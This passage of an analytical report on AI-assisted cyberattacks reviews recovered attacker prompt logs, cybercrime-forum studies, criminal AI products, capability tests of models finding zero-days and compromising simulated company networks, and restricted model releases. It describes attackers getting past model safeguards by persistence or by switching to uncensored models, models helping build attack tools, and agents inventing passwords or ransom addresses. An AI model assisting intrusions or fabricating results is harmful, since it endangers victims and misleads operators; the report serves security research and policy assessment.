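Removing the tool also remains the usual response when its abuse becomes public. ThreatBook, a security company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the open-source version in November. The attacker at the internet provider had already replaced its CyberStrikeAI panel with a renamed and modified copy of ARTEX.

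### CrowdStrike and the government agencies

CrowdStrike, which also responds to break-ins, published its *2026 Global Threat Report* before ARTEX existed. Besides its count of attacks by groups that use AI, the report gives figures for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

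Unlike most of the evidence on AI, breakout time comes from many intrusions and has a consistent definition. AI may have steepened the decline in breakout time in 2025, but the figures can't show by how much, because the average covers all criminal intrusions, with or without AI, and had been dropping for years. CrowdStrike reported 98 minutes for 2021 and 62 for 2023, before agent frameworks were in common use. Over the same period, criminals turned to stolen passwords and legitimate remote-access tools, which also save time.

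Unlike security vendors, government agencies have no products to sell, although a serious threat can help them obtain budgets and powers. They can also learn of incidents that victims keep from the public. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said in December 2026 that it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). CISA's statement supports the companies' claim that attackers are using agent frameworks against important targets.

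The FBI followed on December 5 with a notice about agent frameworks in general. It described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" and listed 102 internet addresses for defenders to check (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). With these addresses, the notice gave outsiders something to test, which Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 didn't do. But the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, so readers can't tell from the notice how large the shift has been. The FBI also said that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, a more cautious description than Google's "without a human in the loop".

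In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and increase the number of attacks. It thought advanced attacks were unlikely to be automated from start to finish before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. If Google's account of exploit_agent is right, full automation arrived slightly early, but for attacks on flaws that software makers had already fixed. Whether those attacks count as "advanced" is debatable, and the agency had also expected skilled attackers to automate the exploitation of flaws.

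## What attackers' own prompt logs and forums show

Attackers sometimes leave their conversations with AI models where other people can read them. AI coding tools keep logs of prompts on the user's computer, often beside instruction files and the programs the model wrote. Anyone who recovers these files can see what the attacker asked for, what the model did and often whether it worked. Attackers also discuss AI with each other on cybercrime forums, where researchers can read thousands of discussions. AI companies don't decide which of these cases become public.

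### Logs recovered from attackers' machines

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published a study of attackers' prompt logs in August 2026. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, and the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found three main uses. Some people had models write malicious software, and others used them to expand criminal campaigns, for example by building a chatbot to defraud cryptocurrency owners. Many more used models to look for flaws in software and websites, some of them probably legally. One user followed the written rules of a private bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and catalogued more than 40 findings. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether the user had a client's permission.

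The sample includes only people who carelessly exposed their own files, so it probably misses the most disciplined attackers. It probably also misses people who gave up after a model's first refusal, since they would have left little to find. Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but does not say how many people it covers. The study therefore shows what some attackers did, but it can't be used to estimate what share of attackers did the same.

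Talos also has a commercial interest. It develops detection methods to improve Cisco's security products, according to a presentation by Cisco Talos (2025). The study recommends that companies use AI agents in their own defense, and Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that companies should not trust the safeguards on AI models. Both pieces of advice could help Cisco sell products. However, much of the study consists of detailed accounts of attackers' failures, which are less useful for selling products.

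OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a smaller case, in which an attacker took over a server and used it to attack others. The case came to light because the server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, a second-hand summary, says the attacker often gave vague instructions and left Claude to plan and carry out the steps. Vague instructions don't necessarily mean the attacker lacked skill, because an expert may also delegate routine work.

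### A novice and a skilled team

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. The clearest novice it describes wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic, but understood little about programming. The model built a basic tool. As the novice reported faults and asked for changes, the tool's purpose became clearer and the model began to object, so the novice had to argue for each repair. Talos does not report that the tool brought down a target.

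The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus were far more capable than the novice, who had asked a model for a product. They used models to build a system that divided the work of an intrusion among more than a dozen specialized agents, and they wrote 15 playbooks for the agents. The system could go from scouting a target to establishing lasting access without human involvement. It ran several campaigns over a period of months and broke into a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

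Talos judged the attackers' skill partly from the same logs and tools it used to judge their results, so anyone who built an impressive system would look skilled for that reason alone. A better test would be whether evidence of skill from before the attackers had AI, such as their earlier programs, predicted what they later achieved.

Several other cases suggest that knowing how to run an operation can matter more than knowing how to program. In one, a person ran a bulk e-mail system that sent real messages to old addresses to find out which were still in use. Talos rated this person intermediate to advanced at running e-mail systems but weaker at programming, and judged that AI had significantly expanded their reach. The model did most of the engineering, but much of its work was fixing faults it had introduced. Gmail eventually began limiting the messages.

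A French-speaking attacker with similarly modest programming skills used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The target list contained 9,180 machines, and the attacker's files held data from 54 of them, or about 0.6 percent. Even such a low success rate can make a largely automated attack worthwhile.

The amount of work a model did was a poor predictor of the result. A Chinese-speaking user's assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's surveillance cameras, but failed to take over a server. Another user's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

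### Refusals that came late or not at all

Talos also found that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to help them without any sophisticated technique, and this was true across models and companies. Models sometimes refused. One would not run an attack on a live website without written authorization, but it helped the same user with other attacks. In the novice's case, the model objected only after it had delivered the basic tool.

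A refusal could also lead an attacker to switch models. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps that handled cryptocurrency. The model's safeguards worked, but they only delayed the attacker, who switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The resulting system copied a database with more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

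Biasini acknowledged that the models also have to serve legitimate security researchers, and some of the compliance Talos saw may have been the right response to a lawful request. The logs also contain little information about safeguards that work outside the conversation. For example, an AI company may have flagged one of these users and closed the account a week later, and the files on the user's computer would not necessarily show it.

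### The dispute over skill

Talos's finding about skill seems to contradict Anthropic, which wrote in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its earlier study of banned accounts, Anthropic had concluded that orchestration, the ability to link many steps of an attack together, had replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk attackers.

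The JadePuffer attack offers some support to both sides. Sysdig, a security company, found that an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. A Sysdig specialist said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But an analyst at Expel, another security company, pointed out that the model might have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the victim's files in a way that allowed recovery. AI may have made it easier to destroy a company's data, but a competent extortionist would have made sure that the bitcoin address worked and the files could be recovered.

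The two positions are compatible if AI lowers the minimum skill for an attack while still rewarding expertise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers achieve the following each month:

| Attacker | Break-ins without AI | Break-ins with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Anthropic's claim suggests that novices can now do something they couldn't do before, while Talos found that experts still achieve far more. Suppose AI raises the number of break-ins from 0 to 1 for each novice and from 10 to 30 for each expert, widening the gap between them from 10 to 29. Which gain matters more for society depends on how many people are in each group. With 1,000 novices and 20 experts, AI adds 1,000 break-ins by novices and 400 by experts. With 100 experts, it would add 2,000 by experts.

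Anthropic still words its claim more strongly than its evidence supports. By "sophisticated attacks" it mainly means campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But one of its three examples is a state espionage operation, which presumably had skilled people, and an attacker working alone may also be skilled. The examples are better evidence that AI replaces labor than that it replaces expertise.

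The table also overstates the novice's gain if a free, ready-made hacking script would have worked as well. Forum discussions provide some evidence on this, because beginners there can choose between a model and many ready-made tools.

### Two studies of cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analyzed 3,203 of them by hand. They later extended the period to July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and analyzed another 575.

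*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses a smaller, more selective sample of 163 threads from 21 forums, chosen from 12,707 search results from January to July 2025. The forums range from beginners' sites to invitation-only ones. Paquette works for Flare Systems, which sells intelligence on cybercriminals and supplied the data and search tools. Flare has a reason to present the forums as worth watching, but the paper criticizes security companies for exaggerating the threat from AI.

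It is unclear how much of the discussion on these forums concerned AI. The CrimeBB search also picked up threads that used words like "model" in other senses. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to sort the 97,895 threads, and it classed only 2,603, or 2.7 percent, as about AI-assisted programming or hacking. About a fifth of those were irrelevant. None of the 11 AI topics that the sorting software identified had more than 100 threads in any month up to December 2025. However, the software failed to assign a topic to 44 percent of the threads on a set of boards devoted to AI, so it probably missed many discussions.

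In the other study, Dupont and colleagues kept 2,264 messages, about 0.3 percent of what they describe as a starting pool of 692,333 posts. But they left out some AI subjects, such as automated cryptocurrency trading. The size of the pool is also hard to reconcile with their statement that Flare collects about 150,000 posts a day. AI-assisted hacking was probably a small part of the conversation, but neither study gives a reliable percentage.

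### What forum members said worked

Members of the CrimeBB forums mostly praised AI for ordinary programming. One had tried ten scripts from the internet for sorting e-mail before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others used models to fill websites with text to earn advertising money, to make automated social media accounts seem more human, and to produce messages, pictures and cloned voices for romance scams. Dupont and colleagues likewise found that AI seemed more promising for fraud and deception than for writing malware.

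Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new flaw or substantially improve malware. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and experienced members warned that users had to understand the code well enough to notice mistakes. This agrees with what Talos found about skill, which makes the finding somewhat more credible because Hughes and colleagues used different evidence and had no security product to sell. The comparison with ready-made scripts also suggests that AI may help novices less than a comparison with no tools would indicate.

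In January 2026, forum members began to adopt Claude widely for programming, though mostly for the general software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. The researchers still saw no major disruption of hacking. But the headline of the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, is now out of date about adoption.

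Public forums give an incomplete picture of how attackers use AI. State services and closed criminal groups have little reason to discuss their methods there, and a member who finds a profitable technique may keep it secret. Some of the apparent criminals are undercover analysts. Neither study could have included the criminal groups whose zero-day exploit Google found in 2026, even if a model did discover the flaw.

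Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving hackers large gains, someone would probably be selling tools or guides based on it. This argument is reasonable for older kinds of hacking tools but weaker for AI, because attackers can often use a commercial product directly. The study describes forum members who asked for AI-driven bots and were generally told to use the legitimate companies' tools. A lack of criminal middlemen could mean that AI is not very useful to criminals, or that they don't need help to use it.

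The forum evidence is more favorable to safeguards than Talos's logs are. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards added enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale abuse, though they could not stop a determined attacker.

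The studies may disagree because they could observe different people. People who are stuck have a reason to ask for help on a forum, while people who keep working produce long logs. Safeguards could discourage many casual users and still fail against most of those who persist. That would help if casual users cause much of the harm, but would help little if most of it comes from teams like the one behind Hephaestus.

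### The market in criminal AI products

Since 2023, sellers on the forums have advertised AI products made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Dupont and colleagues found 27 such products in 50 threads, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many as scams or as ordinary models with their restrictions removed. Buyers also worried that a seller might secretly copy whatever they stole.

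In a 2024 post, which Hughes and colleagues reproduce in altered form, the apparent developers of one much-publicized criminal AI product conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results without it. They also wrote that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model, so "ChatGPT" seems to have been a loose comparison. A criminal brand name is therefore weak evidence that someone has trained a new model for crime.

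No one seems to have established how many of these products are resold commercial models. The closest figure comes from Lin and colleagues, who traced 212 criminal services to only eight underlying ones in 2023 work summarized by Hughes and colleagues. Counting brand names would therefore have greatly overstated the variety of AI systems available to criminals.

Some of the other products run on open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three forums for the names of uncensored models. Only 32 mentioned one, and 20 of those promoted applications built on such models. Many of the rest explained how to build one. The search would have missed sellers who did not name the model they used, so the true number could be higher.

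The developer of a commercial model can cut off all of a reseller's customers by closing one account, but not if the reseller's product runs on a downloaded model. Criminals can also skip specialized products and buy access to the commercial models themselves. In 2025, one seller offered accounts with a Google AI subscription, which normally cost $250 a month, for $80 each. By 2026, forum members were complaining about sellers who took payment for cheap access to Claude and never provided it.

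## Controlled tests of what models can do in attacks

Forum posts and recovered logs come from people who used whatever model they could get, against targets that outsiders know little about. In a controlled test, researchers choose the model, the target and the budget, so they can give two models the same task, repeat it and count the successes. But they have to simplify, so the target is usually smaller than a real one, and often nobody is defending it.

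Researchers use four main designs:

| Design | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles | A model attacks a small system built for the test | Single skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works |
| Real software | A model looks for flaws in programs that people use, or tries to exploit known ones | The ability to find flaws and turn them into working attacks |
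| Simulated company networks | A model starts with access to a network and tries to reach a goal many steps away | The ability to plan and carry out most of an intrusion |
| Trials with people | People attempt the same attack with and without a model | Uplift |

Only trials with people measure uplift directly. The other designs measure what a model can do alone and do not show what an attacker could have done without it.

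### Puzzles that models have outgrown

These puzzles are usually called capture-the-flag challenges, after a kind of hacking competition. The flag is a hidden piece of text, and producing it proves that the model broke in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes levels ranging from puzzles for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to expert puzzles that require at least ten years' experience.

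No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute also estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is roughly a sixfold increase in a year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

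By then the puzzles were too easy to show how much better Mythos Preview was. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, which the institute considers low. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) The human times are also rough, because the institute timed experts on a little over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest.

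### 181 Firefox exploits

Tests on real software produced the best-known results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment for Anthropic with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and came close another 29 times.

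The test was easier than attacking someone's browser. The model started from known flaws, which Firefox's next version fixed. The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. The 181 is the number of successful attempts, not separate flaws. But Opus 4.6 faced the same conditions, so comparing the two models gives strong evidence of a jump in one skill.

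The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks larger on some tests than on others. On CyberGym, a benchmark of flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Opus 4.6 was already good at much of what CyberGym measures, so Mythos Preview had less room to improve there than in the Firefox test, where Opus 4.6 had almost always failed.

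A third test, which Anthropic runs regularly, covers about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, about one in 700 attempts, though an attacker may need only one success.

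### The search for unknown flaws

A model can pass a test on published flaws by repeating answers from its training data. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of a few known Linux flaws. So they also had it look for zero-days, which couldn't have been in its training data.

Researchers ran Mythos Preview inside Claude Code on an isolated machine with a program's source code and gave it a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. Separate copies of the model examined different files, starting with the most promising, and another copy reviewed the reports. The finds included a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote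 an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The total is therefore the fairer estimate of an attacker's cost. It is a small sum for a state service, and it also paid for several dozen other findings.

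Anthropic also reported failures. The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not get past Linux's other defenses to exploit them. Its successful Linux attacks all required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working attack.

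The claim that the model found thousands of serious flaws has weaker support than the individual cases. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The rest of the total depends on the assumption that the unreviewed reports were about as good. Outsiders could check little of this in April, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will later let it prove that it had those files at the time, but not that their contents are right.

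Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, used these results to justify giving only a limited group access to Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack worried the company most.

Anthropic later tested how fast Mythos Preview could exploit N-days. It used flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after the models' training data ended, so memory could not explain the results. Mythos Preview built exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). From 21 Windows patches, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits with their safeguards turned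 off, though not as many.

### The same flaws, given to small models

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, disputed how exclusive these abilities were. In April 2026 its founder extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models in the FreeBSD test recognized the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens.

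The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open model reconstructed the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, and another came close. A third, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

Mythos Preview had to search for the vulnerable code, whereas AISLE gave its models the right function, often with hints such as advice to consider what happens when a number grows too large. Fort concedes that the results are therefore an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search. The models also answered in text and never ran an attack. When Fort asked how they would overcome the main practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution, but several suggested others, which he did not test.

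A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort repeated the test on the repaired function with seven models. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test of one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain serious flaws. A model that catches all ten but also flags 10 percent of the safe functions produces 1,009 reports, 999 of them wrong. A person or other software then has to sort them. AISLE sells a system that does this sorting, so it benefits from the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Anthropic had a similar interest in emphasizing the model.

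AISLE answered the objection about searching with a tool that scans whole collections of code. Its *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the cheapest one in the first test, and also led to new flaws that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside test of the tool on about 50 files with two open models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a second run complicated that result. The choice of files also made the search easier, because the tester knew the flaw was among them.

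AISLE's evidence supports the claim that small models can recognize some serious flaws once a good system has pointed them at the right code, which is narrower than its headline. Much of the added risk from releasing a model like Mythos Preview therefore probably lies in building exploits and combining them, which AISLE did not test in practice.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

By autumn, some tests of exploit building had also become too easy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark. The model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder. Either way, the 39 percent is the better guide to how the model would do against recently discovered flaws.

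The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices without planting any flaws. It solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, solved 34 (15 percent). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

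Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges but only 30 percent of the "medium" ones. Difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict difficulty for a model, so even if a model fails the "elite" challenges, some comparable real targets may not be safe from it.

The success rate in separate tests of evasion hardly changed, from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker has to avoid detection as well as break in, but most other tests don't reward avoiding detection.

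### Attacks on simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the goal. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

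In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not measure what it could do with the equipment. A newer version of the model finished both networks in May.

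| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
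| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. Two models that each succeed 45 percent of the time would have scores out of ten that differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, though the first success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely. The results for Zero Energy leave much less doubt, because a model that succeeds 75 percent of the time would get 12 out of 12 only about 3 percent of the time.

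Zero Energy is also a much harder target. The AI Security Institute designed it with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute gave it many of the protections a careful company would use and did not plant a route to the goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 1, 2026) reports that the models found attack paths that nobody had intended. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

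GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Much of the news coverage gave the time of the fastest run, about five hours. Some articles compared those five hours with the five months people had spent on the network, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes were spent building the test, not breaking in.

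A setup error made the test easier than the institute had planned. The models started without passwords, but they could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models can spread through a network than of how well they can break in from outside. The institute had also turned off one Windows protection for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same conditions, so they do not explain why it failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

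OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack should meet refusals and filters, so the results show what the models could do if the safeguards fail or someone gets around them.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Doing so requires volunteers, a fair comparison and a task that people can finish in a reasonable time.

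In 2024, Meta ran a trial to test whether its open-weight model Llama 3 405B helped people carry out simulated cyberattacks. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person first attempted an attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

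Practice should have helped people on the second attack, so the lack of a clear gain is fairly good evidence against a large effect. But a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate one. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 31 people to work with a model and 31 to work without it, and the model raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent. The trial would find no statistically significant difference nearly two times in three, even though that gain is substantial. Llama 3 also gave advice in a chat window, while the models of 2026 can carry out the attack themselves, so Meta's result provides very little evidence about them.

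Anthropic says that engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview, a newer model, in the evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. This anecdote suggests that beginners could gain a lot, but Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried, how many failed or what they could have done with another model. They were also professional engineers with far more technical knowledge than the novice in Cisco's logs who wanted a denial-of-service tool.

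A trial that could inform a release decision would need at least three groups: one with ordinary hacking tools, one that also has the best open-weight model, and one with the new model. Marginal risk depends on the difference between the last two. Each group would need both beginners and experts, because a model that can carry out a whole attack might help beginners most, while one that needs supervision might mainly help experts. Without such a comparison, the 12 successful attacks on Zero Energy can't show how many more break-ins would follow if anyone could use the model without safeguards.

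### How a test differs from a real attack

The biggest difference from a real attack is that nobody was defending the test networks. The Last Ones had no defenders at all, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate and respond.

Defenders matter most in long attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5 percent chance of alerting a team that would then stop the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 would be 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 1 percent per step, it would be about 72 percent. Nobody has published the real figure for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but its predecessor's lack of progress in the evasion tests is a reason to think that detection could still stop many attacks. However, a criminal can try a hundred companies, and breaking into 19 of them would still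 be worthwhile.

Testers also give a model a clear goal and a way to know when it has succeeded. A real intruder often has to find out what is valuable, keep access for weeks and turn stolen data into money. Intruders also have a harder time checking a model's results. In Anthropic's search for flaws, a program that detects memory errors confirmed each crash automatically, which ruled out invented findings. The operators of GTG-1002 had no such check and had to deal with passwords that Claude had made up.

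Budgets this large are unlikely to deter a criminal. GTG-2002 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, over 400 times the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy, and a gang that collected that much could afford many failed runs. The simulations' small size could make them either easier or harder to attack than a real company, which has more machines to get lost in but also more forgotten accounts and more staff who might give away a password.

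In other ways, the tests understate what a determined attacker could do. The AI Security Institute uses simple software around the models it tests and caps their budgets, and it found that the models were still making progress on The Last Ones when the budget ran out. It calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A real attacker could build better software around the model, as the team behind Hephaestus did, or step in when the model got stuck. Unlike testers, who have to attack the network they are given, attackers can also choose their targets.

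### Test results beside the field evidence

The attacks that Anthropic has reported mostly involved models weaker than its best. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 took place in 2025, months before Mythos Preview existed. The later cases probably also depended on generally available models, and all of GTG-50020's attempts to access an unreleased model failed. Field reports therefore lag behind the tests, and the lack of an attack as sophisticated as the one on Zero Energy is weak evidence about what newer models would make possible.

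Test results for older models match what attackers did with them fairly well. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The GTG-10007 case is consistent with this: agents suggested many possible zero-days, but Anthropic reported no successful use of them against a real target.

Test results match attackers' observed use of models less closely for work inside networks. Models could already complete many steps of The Last Ones by early 2026, yet few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude for lateral movement. Attackers may not yet have known what the models could do inside networks.

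Attackers seem to have started using AI to exploit N-days within months of tests showing that models could do it. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a model could turn a patch into an attack in hours, and in November Google described hackers whose agents did this automatically. The hackers may have used a weaker model than Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when run without safeguards.

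Attackers may have little use for models' most advanced abilities while easier methods still work. A criminal who can break into an internet provider through a badly protected web application has little reason to spend 15 hours on a network like Zero Energy. Spies have more reason to, because they can't swap a well-guarded ministry for an easier target. They also try hardest to keep their break-ins out of public reports.

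## How restricted releases have worked so far

After testing Claude Mythos Preview's security skills, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Over the next six months, Anthropic extended access to many more users, with different precautions at each step.

### Project Glasswing

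Anthropic called the first step Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Members could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

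When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a small group of members could protect a very large number of people. But some members also sell security products, and Glasswing gave them a tool their competitors lacked. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

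On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of these organizations' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check the selection. Every new member also gives attackers like GTG-50020 another possible route to the model.

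### More flaws than people could fix

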